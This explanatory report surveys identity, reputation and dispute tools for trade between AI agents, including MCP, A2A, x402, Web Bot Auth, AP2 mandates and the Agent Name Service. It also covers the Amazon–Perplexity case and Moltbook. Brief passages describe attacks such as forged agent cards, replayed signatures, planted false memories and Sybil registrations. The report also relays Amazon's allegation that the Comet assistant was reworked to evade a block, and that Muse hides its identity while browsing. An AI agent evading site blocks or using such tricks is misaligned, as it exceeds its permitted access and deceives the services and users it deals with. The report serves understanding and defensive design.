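# Identity, reputation and dispute tools for AI agents

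## What are these tools, and why do AI agents need them?

AI agents are programs built on an AI model that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as calling tools, sending messages and making payments. Since 2024, developers have enabled them to do business with one another, including with agents run by strangers. Identity tools show which agent another agent is dealing with and who is responsible for it. Reputation tools record how an agent has behaved. Dispute tools hold the payment for a job and settle who gets it if the job goes wrong. Most of these tools date from 2025 or 2026.

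Suppose a travel writer asks her agent for a table of 3,000 public swimming pools, with opening hours and entry fees. The agent searches a public directory, finds another agent that offers to compile datasets, and pays it $40. Within the hour, it receives a file with 3,000 rows, but several hundred of the pools closed years ago and many of the fees look made up. The writer's agent asks for the money back. The selling agent replies that it delivered the 3,000 rows ordered.

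The writer has three separate questions. The first is who the other party is. She has a name in a directory and the address that took her payment, but she can't trace either to a person. The second is how the seller has behaved before. It may have cheated fifty buyers, or this may be its first job, and she cannot tell. The third is who decides whether 3,000 bad rows meet an order for 3,000 rows. Answering one question does not answer the others. A seller with a passport on file can still do poor work, and a fair arbitrator is little help once the seller has the money and no reason to return it.

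### Parties, keys and ledgers

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, such as the writer in the example. Its operator is whoever runs it. If the writer uses a commercial assistant, the operator is the company that sells the assistant. The seller's agent might belong to a lone developer who is both principal and operator. An agent's configuration is the model, instructions, tools and memory that together determine how it behaves. Any of these can change while the agent's name in the directory stays the same. Many copies of one design can also run at once, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) points out that two copies may serve different users, behave differently and so deserve different treatment.

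Many of these tools rely on two cryptographic techniques, digital signatures and hashes. A digital signature is a mark that only the holder of a secret number, the private key, can attach to a message, and that anyone can check with a matching public key. If the seller's agent signs its offer, the writer can later show that whoever holds that key made the offer and that nobody has altered it since. A hash is a short string (256 bits in the widely used SHA-256) that a public formula produces from a file of any size. Changing one digit in the file produces a very different string. Signing software usually hashes the message, then signs the hash, so one short signature can cover a whole dataset. With a signed hash from the day of delivery, the writer could settle any dispute about which file the seller sent.

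She could not settle the dispute over whether the file was any good. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest that organisations sign the records of what their own agents do. They add that a signature proves only that the signer committed to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened. An agent's table of entry fees could be signed even if the fees were invented.

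A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies and extend under shared rules, so no single computer can rewrite an old entry. A wallet is software that holds a user's or an agent's private keys, and signing a transfer with one of these keys moves money on the ledger. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds records or money and acts on them by fixed rules. It could hold the writer's $40 and release it once a named address signs its approval, but it could not phone the swimming pools. Chan and colleagues see this as the main limit of smart contracts for agents, because many agreements depend on facts in the outside world, and a contract cannot act on those facts without a reliable digital source for them.

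Keys cost almost nothing to make, so a party such as the seller of the swimming-pool table could quickly use two old tricks. In a Sybil attack, one party operates many false identities, for example to write its own reviews. Chan and colleagues cite a fraudster who generated music synthetically, streamed it from many fake accounts and took millions of dollars from Spotify. In whitewashing, a party with a poor record drops its identity and starts again under a new one.

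### What the protocols do and leave out

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format that AI agents use to call outside tools and data sources, such as a calendar or a company database. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, 2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

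Agent2Agent (A2A) is a common format for handing work from one agent to another. An agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists what the agent can do and how to reach it. A second agent reads the card, sends a task and receives the result. Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) dates the first announcement of A2A to 9 April 2025.

x402 puts a payment inside an ordinary web request. The server answers a request with its price, the client sends the request again with a signed payment attached, and the server delivers. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced it in May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Partners Linux Foundation to Build Internet-Native Payment Layer*, and the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced in April 2026 that it would take the protocol over.

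These protocols would let the writer's agent do everything in the story, and none of them would have warned it not to. MCP lets a tool carry hints about itself, for instance that it only reads data. The project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), tells clients to treat those hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but this leaves open how a client should decide which servers to trust. A2A hides even more by design. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, explains that a client hiring another agent gets a card, a task number and the task's status, but cannot see that agent's model, tools, memory or plan.

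The card itself may be forged. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both MCP and A2A, warns that an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address that receives the work. Version 1.0 of A2A specifies how to sign a card and check the signature, which helps against forgery but doesn't stop a seller with a genuine signed card from making up the entry fees.

Coinbase says that under x402's two main payment schemes, payments are irreversible once settled, there are no chargebacks, and buyers are responsible for choosing whom to pay. To give a refund, the seller has to send a new payment. Coinbase also runs the Bazaar, a directory that lists any paid service that has settled a payment through its system. Coinbase tells buyers to treat the directory as "a catalog, not an endorsement" and to set spending limits. These limits cap what a buyer can lose to a bad listing, so the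 writer lost $40 rather than her whole balance.

### What eBay has that an open network lacks

Online markets dealt with a version of this problem in the 1990s. Buyers and sellers on eBay are strangers too, but they all deal through one company. A seller's account lasts for years and carries its ratings with it, and eBay can close the account if the seller cheats. Because the company collects legal names and bank details from the people it pays, a banned seller needs a new name and bank account to return, and a cheated buyer has someone to pursue. These measures reinforce each other. Ratings would mean little if sellers could easily discard them, and the identity check and the threat of exclusion make that difficult. The system is still imperfect, and Reid and colleagues mention outsourced teams that post fake reviews on shopping sites.

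Whether agents can use these methods depends on where they meet. Reid and colleagues classify deployments by how much governance the agents share. Inside one organisation, or in a marketplace whose members have agreed to shared rules, somebody can check identities on entry and expel cheats, so eBay's methods should work fairly well. In what Reid and colleagues call open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure, no central party vouches for strangers, and nobody has the authority to issue compulsory identities or to shut an agent down everywhere. Coinbase's Bazaar, for example, has no delisting mechanism. A service drops out of its search results when it stops getting traffic, and becomes inactive when it stops responding to routine checks.

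AI agents are not legal entities, so anyone with a claim has to bring it against someone behind the agent. Chan and colleagues observed in early 2025 that banks and many web services already authenticate their users, but no comparable system covered dealings between agents. Reid and colleagues add that agents' identities are transient and that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to them.

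They advise organisations that enter open environments to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it looks at first, because an adversary can easily manipulate the record others judge it by. That is sensible for a bank, but taken literally it also rules out the swimming-pool order, since nobody pays in advance for work from someone they assume will cheat them. Identity, reputation and dispute tools are attempts to provide the safeguards eBay has without relying on a central company like eBay.

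### Agent infrastructure and agent markets

Chan and colleagues call such tools agent infrastructure, meaning technical systems and shared protocols that sit outside agents and shape how agents affect their surroundings. They compare this infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras, and work on the agent itself, such as training it to follow instructions, to driving lessons. They argue for building infrastructure because agents are hard to make robust against manipulation, so a company that wants to rely on them may need assurance from somewhere else.

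"Infrastructure for AI Agents" lists nine kinds of infrastructure under three functions. Attribution ties actions and properties to an agent or, where needed, to a person or company. Interaction covers the channels and commitments agents use to deal with others, including escrow, where a third party or a smart contract holds money until set conditions are met. Response covers reporting incidents and using rollbacks to void or undo what an agent did.

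In the swimming pool example, the list best covers the other party's identity. It covers that party's past behavior much less, and mentions a reviewing system for agents only as a research question. The list also doesn't include a judge. A rollback could return the $40, but Chan and colleagues treat when a decision should be undone as a separate question, and in their example of a reversible trade they assume that an independent third party makes the finding.

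Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these tools can fail. An agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, so early adopters benefit little. Certificates can be worse than having none. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often carried out no checks, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence from 2009 that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A seal that is easy to get appeals most to those who otherwise struggle to appear trustworthy, and there is no obvious reason why agents' operators should differ from website owners.

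Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe the market that the infrastructure would serve as a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. Such an economy may be designed or may emerge on its own. It may also be more or less permeable, meaning that events inside it spill over into the human economy and back. No single actor can set the degree of permeability, since it results from many people's choices. If nothing changes, they expect an unplanned and highly permeable economy, with agents trading in the ordinary economy at speeds no human can supervise. They point to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading.

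For reputation, they propose signed credentials. A marketplace signs a statement that a seller completed a job, the seller keeps the statement, and the next buyer checks the signature. The seller can then take its track record from one marketplace to another. They acknowledge that a buyer should believe a credential only if it trusts the issuer. The swimming-pool seller, for example, could set up its own marketplace and issue itself a hundred credentials.

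Tomašev and colleagues suggest countering false identities with proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to a distinct human. They suggest it mainly for schemes that share out resources. They also acknowledge that regulators might even outlaw transactions with unregistered agents. Chan and colleagues are more cautious. They want it to be possible to tie an agent to a legal identity, but not necessarily compulsory, because losing anonymity can endanger people and deter whistleblowers.

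### The state of the trade by 2026

It is hard to say how much of this commerce exists. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) reports that Agentverse, an open platform for agents, had more than 36,000 agents in its registry (a shared record that lists agents under lasting identifiers) in early 2026. Coinbase counts more than 100 million transactions through its own x402 service. The x402 Foundation, which the Linux Foundation opened in July 2026, has 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Stripe (Linux Foundation, 2026). But these figures measure sign-ups and payments, which don't always involve hiring. An agent might, for example, pay a fraction of a cent for a weather report.

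Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 organisations rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, even across their own departments. Some of the clearest examples of A2A in use involve companies that already know each other. *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) describes Huawei's phone assistant passing tasks to agents inside apps on Huawei's own platform. The consultations may have missed much of what hobbyists do. OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in January 2026, already deals with services across the open web without any list of approved counterparties. Still, a purchase like the writer's looks possible but unusual, and developers have built most of the trust tools before there is much of the trade they are meant for.

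The main dates are below. Two standards for the Ethereum blockchain were also proposed in the same period: ERC-8004, for registries of agents and their reviews, and ERC-8183, for holding payment until someone approves the work.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP | McCaffrey |
| January 2025 | *Infrastructure for AI Agents* appears | Chan and colleagues |
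| April 2025 | Google announces A2A | Google |
| May 2025 | Coinbase introduces x402 | PYMNTS |
| May 2025 | Microsoft announces Entra Agent ID | Dey and Viradecha |
| June 2025 | Google donates A2A to the Linux Foundation | Google |
| November 2025 | Entra Agent ID enters public preview | Dey and Viradecha |
| January 2026 | Mastercard launches Agent Pay in Australia | Reid and colleagues |
| March 2026 | A2A reaches version 1.0 | Ghumare |
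| April 2026 | Linux Foundation announces the x402 Foundation | Linux Foundation |
| July 2026 | x402 Foundation begins operating | Linux Foundation |
| July 2026 | MCP's fifth specification appears | Anthropic |
| August 2026 | A2A joins the Agentic AI Foundation | Agentic AI Foundation |

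## How does an agent show who it is and for whom it acts?

Suppose the travel writer now wants a waterproof camera and tells her agent to buy one for up to $200 before Friday. An online camera shop receives an order from a program that presents itself as her agent. The shop may want to know who it is dealing with, but "agent identity" can mean four things.

Control of a key means that whoever sent the order holds a particular private key. A name in a directory ties that key to an entry that others can look up, such as a web address. Authority from a principal means that the writer allowed this purchase, within these limits. Configuration is what is running behind the name. An agent can have one of these without the others. A thief who copies the key controls it as fully as its owner does. The writer's genuine agent has no authority to buy anything if she has cancelled the order.

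The shop may not need all four. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that knowing which software sent a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. A shop can also confirm that an agent has authority without learning who granted it.

### Signed web requests

Websites already try to tell programs apart. Most programs send a User-Agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot, and many sites keep lists of the internet addresses that known bots use. According to *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), both methods are weak. Anyone can type another bot's name into the string, and the address of a rented cloud server belongs to the cloud company, so it does little to identify the firm that runs the agent.

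Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, are writing a replacement known as Web Bot Auth. They are doing so at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's technical standards. It works in four steps:

1. The company that provides the agent makes a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a web address it controls.
2. The agent adds three lines to each request: the web address, a description of what it has signed and for how long, and the signature itself.
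3. The shop fetches the public key from that address, or uses a copy it saved earlier, and checks the signature.
4. The shop decides what to do. It can admit, slow down or block everything that comes under that address.

A valid signature proves control of a key and ties the key to a name, in this case the web address. Meunier and Major state that it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Because the provider holds the key, a shop could see the same name for every customer of a large commercial assistant. A provider can also abandon one address and start again at another. The protocol has no safeguard against this because it was designed for honest clients that want sites to recognise them.

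The minimum signature covers the name of the site but not the page, the type of request or the contents. Anyone who sees a signed request to the camera shop could use its signature for a different order there until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of at most 24 hours. Ordinary web encryption hides requests from outsiders, but not from a company that relays the shop's traffic. An agent can prevent its signature from being used for a different order by also signing the page address and a hash of the order. Meunier and Major leave this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and hashing the contents would slow down the rest.

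Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, applies the same technique to shopping. Visa approves agents and publishes their keys in a directory. The agent's signature covers the shop's site and page and includes a one-time number, so the shop can reject a copied signature. A tag shows whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay, and the agent can pass on details that help the shop match the order to an existing customer. The shop can therefore identify the agent and confirm that Visa approved it. But because the shop doesn't receive the writer's own signature on her spending limit, it has to rely on Visa and the agent's operator for the claim that she wanted the camera.

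### Agent cards and the Agent Name Service

Under A2A, each agent publishes a card that its operator fills in. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (Vaziry, Rodriguez Garzon and Küpper, 2025) lists the fields that every card had to contain in mid-2025: the agent's name, a description, a web address, a version number, the optional features it supports, the file types it accepts and returns, and its skills. An unsigned card fetched from an agent's own site shows only that whoever controls the site put it there. A signature also proves that the holder of a certain key approved the card, but not that the agent has the listed skills or is running the stated version.

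A buyer also has to find the card. Vaziry and colleagues describe three ways: fetching it from a standard location on a site the buyer already knows, searching a curated registry, or typing in the details for a private network. None of these helps much with strangers on the open internet. Vaziry and colleagues propose putting each card in a smart contract on a public blockchain, where anyone could read it and only its owner could change it. The Identity Registry in ERC-8004 likewise gives an agent a lasting entry on Ethereum. Such an entry keeps outsiders from tampering with a card, but the owner can still write anything on it.

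*TessIndex* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) identifies these self-declared skills as a main weakness of existing registries. It proposes testing an agent's claimed abilities before listing them and recording proof of the result on a blockchain. That would give a buyer more evidence than a card does, provided the agent that passed the test is the one that later does the work.

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is modelled on the Domain Name System, the directory that turns a name such as wikipedia.org into the numerical address of a server. An operator registers a name for its agent and receives a certificate, a signed statement from a recognised authority that a given key belongs to that name. Another agent looks up the name, finds out where to send requests and checks the certificate. Goenka and colleagues add that agents can also search ANS by capability and that it has adapters for A2A and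 MCP. Vaziry and colleagues note the drawback that everyone has to trust the central authorities that issue the certificates.

ANS is now a Linux Foundation project. In *AI agents still have a trust problem. The solution is waiting*, Sine (2026) writes that ANS would let agents verify who stands behind another agent and "confirm what they are authorized to do". Sine is chief strategy and legal officer of GoDaddy, which sells domain names and contributed to the standard. A directory can prove control of a key and tie it to a name, and it can list the powers an operator has declared for its agent. But the writer privately gave her agent permission this morning to buy a camera, and no public directory would have a record of that permission.

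### A permission to spend $200

To prove its authority, an agent needs evidence from its principal, such as a delegation credential. This is a signed statement of what the principal allows the agent to do, within what limits and until when.

Many websites already handle delegation with OAuth, the standard behind the screens where you let an app see your calendar. The user logs in to the calendar service and approves a list of permissions, and the service gives the app a token, a string that the app sends with each request. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Identity Framework*, argues that this suits agents badly because OAuth identifies the registered app but not the individual agents running inside it. Developers also list an app's permissions in advance, while a language model chooses its actions as it runs. Withdrawing access cuts off the whole app, not just the agent that misbehaved. This criticism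 is a little too harsh, since Rich Authorization Requests, an extension from 2023, lets an app request permission for a single payment of a stated amount to a stated payee.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth with a scheme that uses three tokens. The first comes from the user's ordinary login and identifies her, the second describes the agent, and the third links the two and states what the agent may do and for how long. The paper also suggests translating the user's instructions into structured rules that a computer can enforce. For example, a limit of $200 could replace "Don't spend too much", which different models interpret differently.

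Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, does something similar for purchases, with signed statements called mandates. If the user is present at the checkout, she signs a cart mandate, which fixes the goods and price. If she wants the agent to buy while she is away, she signs an intent mandate beforehand that states her conditions. The card network and the bank then receive a payment mandate, which shows that an agent took part and whether the user was there.

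Combining these tools, the camera purchase could go like this:

1. The agent drafts a mandate: one waterproof camera, at most $200 including delivery, before Friday. The mandate also carries a serial number and the agent's public key. The writer reads it on her phone and signs it with a key stored there.
2. The agent finds a camera for $180. The shop draws up a cart with the item, price, delivery address and refund terms, and signs it, so it cannot raise the price later.
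3. The agent sends back the cart and the mandate, and signs a fresh number that the shop has just chosen. A thief with a copy of the mandate could not do this without the agent's private key.
4. The shop checks the writer's signature, the agent's signature, the total, the date and whether she has cancelled the mandate. To connect the first signature to a real customer, it needs somebody to vouch for the writer's key, most likely her bank or the company behind her digital wallet.
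5. The bank receives the payment request with hashes of the cart and mandate. It can approve the payment, refuse it or ask the writer.

The shop can make these checks automatically only if the limits are in a form a program can read. The code that Google first published had separate fields for the permitted shops, the products, refundability and the expiry date, but not for a maximum price. The user's other conditions went into a plain-language description, and Google planned to add more fields for purchases made while the user was absent. With that version, the shop's software could have checked the Friday deadline reliably but would have had to interpret a sentence to find the $200 maximum.

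A signature also doesn't show how much the agent has already spent. If the agent showed the mandate to two shops at the same moment and bought a $180 camera from each, both shops would see a valid permission and a price below the limit. Somebody has to keep a running total, and the bank is the obvious choice because both payments pass through it.

Revocation has the same difficulty. Once the writer has signed the mandate, copies may exist that she cannot delete. She can tell her bank or wallet company to mark the serial number as cancelled, but this works only if the shop or the bank looks it up before the money moves. Sharif proposes an "agent passport" that anyone holding the issuer's public key could check offline. Offline checks are fast and reveal less to the issuer, but a shop that relies on them will not notice a cancellation until it next fetches the list of cancellations. Short expiry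 dates limit the damage. Under x402, a settled payment is final, so a cancellation that arrives after settlement cannot reverse it.

### When the agent hires another agent

The writer's agent may pass the job to a second agent that specialises in cameras. If the first agent hands over its private key, the shop cannot tell the two apart, and the second agent can do anything the first could.

OAuth has had a better method, called token exchange, since 2020. The first agent gives its token to the authorisation server, which issues a new one for the specialist. The new token can still name the writer as the person for whom the purchase is made, the specialist as the current actor and the first agent as an earlier actor. But the standard requires the shop to base its decision only on the current actor and the token's main contents, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The list of agents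 helps people work out later what happened, but does not by itself stop an agent in the middle from passing on more power than it should.

A chain of narrowing permissions can show for whom an agent acts. For example, a writer allows her agent to spend up to $200 before Friday, and the agent signs a further statement allowing a specialist to spend up to $190 at one shop before Wednesday. The shop accepts the order only if each permission stays within the limits of the one before it. Macaroons, a type of credential designed for cloud services, support this narrowing because their holders can add conditions but cannot remove them. Vaziry and colleagues describe a payment protocol, L402, that already uses them.

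A web request can carry Web Bot Auth signatures from two agents. Meunier and Major warn that this is not delegation, although it can look like it. A signature that covers another shows only that the earlier one was there, and does not express consent or authority.

Narrow limits also don't protect all of the writer's interests. The specialist will probably learn her address and what she wants, even though she may never have heard of the company that runs it. She could forbid further delegation in the original mandate, or require the agent to ask her first. Flanagan asks what the service at the other end needs to know about such subagents, and doubts that everyone in a transaction needs to know everything about them.

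### What a silent update changes

The table compares what each tool proves when it works as intended.

| Tool | Control of a key | Name in a directory | Authority from a principal | Configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Yes | A web address | No | No |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Yes | Visa's directory | No signed limit from the user | No |
| A2A card, unsigned | No | A web address | No | Operator's claim only |
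| A2A card, signed | Yes | If someone vouches for the key | No | Operator's claim only |
| Agent Name Service | Yes | Yes | No | Registered version only |
| OAuth token | Only if tied to a key | The registered app | Yes | No |
| AP2 mandate | The user's key | No | Yes | No |

Configuration is the hardest of the four to prove. Sine writes that ANS lets a business check whether an agent's software matches its registered version and whether its software or owner has changed. He gives the example of a company that uses an agent to choose suppliers. One of the suppliers buys the agent, keeps its software and domain name, and nudges it to recommend the supplier's own products. The software would still pass the check because it hasn't changed. The company would have to learn of the sale, which depends on the new owner reporting it or the registry finding out.

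The usual way to bind a name to a configuration is to hash the agent's files and put the hash in its registry entry or certificate. The hash shows what the operator registered, which may differ from what is running now. To detect a difference, remote attestation uses a special chip that measures the program as it loads and signs the measurement with a key built into the hardware. A buyer then compares the measurement with the registered hash. Goenka and colleagues plan to use such chips.

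But many agents send text to a model on another company's servers, and the files on the agent's side hold only that model's name. If the company replaces the model and keeps the name, every hash on the agent's side stays the same, as do the agent's key, its directory entry and the writer's mandate. All the checks in the camera example would still succeed, though the program that picks the camera may now behave quite differently. The agent's operator might not know about the change.

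Attestation would detect this only if the model company also ran the model on attested hardware, or signed each answer together with the exact model version that produced it. An operator running an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, could do this without another company's help. A company with a secret model could publish a hash of it without revealing the model, but would have to announce every change, including small ones made to save money.

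Memory causes another problem, because an agent that remembers its customers changes with every conversation. If the hash covers its memory, the agent gets a new identity several times a day. Leaving memory out avoids this, but then someone can plant a false memory that alters the agent's behaviour without changing the hash.

Buyers can also test a model from the outside. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to commercial services and to a reference copy of the model each service advertised, then used a statistical test to check whether the two sets of answers could plausibly come from the same source. They tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from the reference copy's. This shows that a model's name was a poor guide to what a customer was getting, but it doesn't prove that the 11 companies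 cheated, since compressing a model to run it more cheaply also changes its answers. The test needs a trusted reference copy, which outsiders don't have for secret models, and it would probably miss a change that affects only one rare kind of request.

### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents at the end of 2025. Twenty-one had no documented default of telling users or third parties that they were AI. Seven published stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges that a website could check. At least six used browser-like strings and IP addresses that made their traffic resemble a person's. Unusually, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests cryptographically. Because the index relies on documentation, some of the 21 may disclose more in practice.

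Identity checks are also rare on the servers that agents call. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 MCP servers in April 2026 and reports that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, no message signing and no protection against replayed messages. He has an interest in this result because his company works on AI security and he is proposing a remedy. Still, the figure is not surprising, since most of these servers began as small developer tools.

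### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon is suing Perplexity, an AI search company, over an agent that did not identify itself. The agent is an assistant in Perplexity's web browser, Comet, that can shop for its user. Amazon requires all AI agents to act transparently in its store, according to its complaint, as quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon blocked Comet with a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version designed to evade it. Amazon sued in November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

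In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused that order about a week later and threw it out on 4 August. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions on where to click. Only the browser, on the user's computer, contacts Amazon. The federal hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the person accessing Amazon's computers. A claim under California law failed for the same reason.

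The ruling is narrow. The judges refused to "establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). In a footnote, they noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asks where this leaves users, who might now be the ones Amazon could sue.

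Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

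A day earlier, Amazon had begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant. Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords and had refused a request to remove Amazon from the service.

Web Bot Auth would let Comet or Muse identify itself, but it would settle only part of this dispute. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and also wants the right to turn them away. A site can use a single rule to block an agent that signs its requests, so an operator that expects a refusal has a reason not to sign. Meunier and Major allow clients to decline to sign and allow sites to treat signed and unsigned requests as they like. The signature would also identify the provider rather than the user, whom the Ninth Circuit treated as the one who accessed the site.

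### Standards and privacy at the end of 2026

None of the IETF's work on agent identity is a finished standard. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless its author renews it. An individual draft represents only its author's views. A working group that adopts a draft has agreed to develop it, but the draft may still change a great deal or never become a standard.

Meunier and Major's protocol became a working-group draft on 1 September 2026, according to the document history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Sharif's framework and the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) are individual proposals. The latter, which Meunier's project hosts, would let an agent publish its purpose and expected request rate alongside its keys. It is separate from the similarly named A2A card.

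At the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, the working groups on OAuth and on the identity of running software held a joint session. Flanagan writes that participants discussed how loosely OAuth has distinguished between a piece of software and one running copy of it. Another session, on tracing what agents do under delegated authority, was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF uses to find out whether there is enough interest to start a working group. Flanagan does not report an agreed answer from either session.

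Her own concern is that identifying agents will also identify the people who use them. Websites already track people, but an agent's requests may show more than a browsing history does. She writes that a history might show someone visited several airline sites, while a request could show that they want a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. She accepts that identifying software need not identify its user, but she worries that the information agents exchange to establish trust could let different services link one person's activities.

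The privacy risk depends on who holds the key. If a large company signs for all its customers, a shop sees only the company's name and can't tell the writer from millions of others. A developer who runs her own agent under her own web address would be recognisable at every site it visits. Mandates carry more risk because the user signs them herself. If the writer signs with the same key at the camera shop and at an online pharmacy, the two can compare records and find that they share a customer.

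Meunier and Major state that their protocol does not provide anonymous authentication. The working group is considering a separate proposal that might, an individual draft called "Anonymous Bot Authentication". The agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting allotted 40 minutes to this draft, as much as to the main protocol (IETF, 2026). Anonymity necessarily conflicts to some extent with Meunier and Major's first objective, which is for a site to recognise a party it has dealt with before. The writer could use a different key at every shop to keep the pharmacy from learning about her camera, but the pharmacy then couldn't check whether she had paid for the camera.

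## Can an agent be traced to a person or firm that answers for it?

The seller of the swimming-pool table had a name in a directory and a payment address that received the travel writer's $40. Suppose it had also signed its offer. To get her money back, the writer would have to trace the offer to a key, the key to an account, the account to its operator, and the operator to the principal who profited from the sale. Any link can fail even if the earlier ones hold, so she may have a valid identifier and still not know where to send a claim.

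| Link | What would establish it | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Action to key | A signature on the offer | The agent signed nothing, or a thief copied the key |
| Key to account | A directory entry that lists the key | An intruder changed the entry, or several people share the key |
| Account to operator | A name that somebody checked | The directory checked only an email address, or the account has changed hands |
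| Operator to principal | The operator's customer records | The operator kept none, won't share them or has disappeared |

Even if an agent can be traced to a person or firm, the firm may have no assets, or the person may be in a country where suing over $40 isn't worthwhile.

### How owners claimed agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had trouble with all four links in its first week. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened it on 28 January 2026 as a forum where agents post and people only watch. Most of its members ran on the open-source agent OpenClaw, which first appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot and took its present name in late January.

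Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes how an agent joined Moltbook. Its owner sent it a link to a page of instructions. The agent registered itself and gave the owner a second link to claim it. The owner then posted a message on X (formerly Twitter) to prove ownership. According to AgentBets, a guide for people who run betting agents, the message contained a code that Moltbook had issued at registration, and Moltbook marked the agent as claimed once it found the post.

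Registration also gave the agent an API key, which worked as a password, unlike the private keys described earlier. The agent sent the key with every request and did not sign anything, so Moltbook could not later prove to an outsider which key holder had written a post.

Claiming an agent on Moltbook tied it to an X account, not to a person. One Moltbook account called itself Grok, after the AI model made by Elon Musk's xAI, and passed the check because the real Grok account on X had posted the confirmation. *Moltbook*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that a prankster admitted to arranging this with an "exploit". Alexander guesses that asking Grok to post the words might have been enough. Claiming was also optional, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

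Moltbook nevertheless offered its accounts to other websites as identification. Agents earned karma, a score that rose with upvotes and fell with downvotes. An agent could request a token that lasted an hour and give it to another site, which sent it to Moltbook and received the agent's profile. In AgentBets's example, the profile gives the agent's name, karma, number of posts and creation date, and whether a person has claimed it. AgentBets suggests that a data provider could require karma above 500 for live data and above 2,000 for historical data. HOL, an outside registry, can count Moltbook karma towards its own trust score for an agent.

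AgentBets argues this arrangement gives confidence that "there's accountability behind every agent". But the profile in its example doesn't name the owner. A site could look up the X account on the agent's public page, but nobody had checked whose account it was.

### Seventeen thousand owners

By the end of January, Moltbook was advertising 1.5 million registered agents. Researchers at the security firm Wiz got into its database and found about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents (*Hacking Moltbook*). Moltbook did not limit registrations, so anyone could register millions of agents with a short program.

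The average of 88 is misleading. Gal Nagli, one of the Wiz researchers, told Fortune (2026) that he had directed his agent to register a million accounts. *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of activity on the site, links 2,328 agents to Schlicht's X account, which he used for maintenance and testing, but no more than four to any other account. If that pattern held across the site, 17,000 owners could account for roughly 70,000 agents, and well over a million registered agents would have had no owner.

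Far fewer agents took part than registered. *Governance by Design* (2026) cites a count of about 90,700 active agents over three weeks. By October, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia had counted about 185,000 active agents in more than 4 million posts (*Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, 2026).

### What the exposed keys allowed

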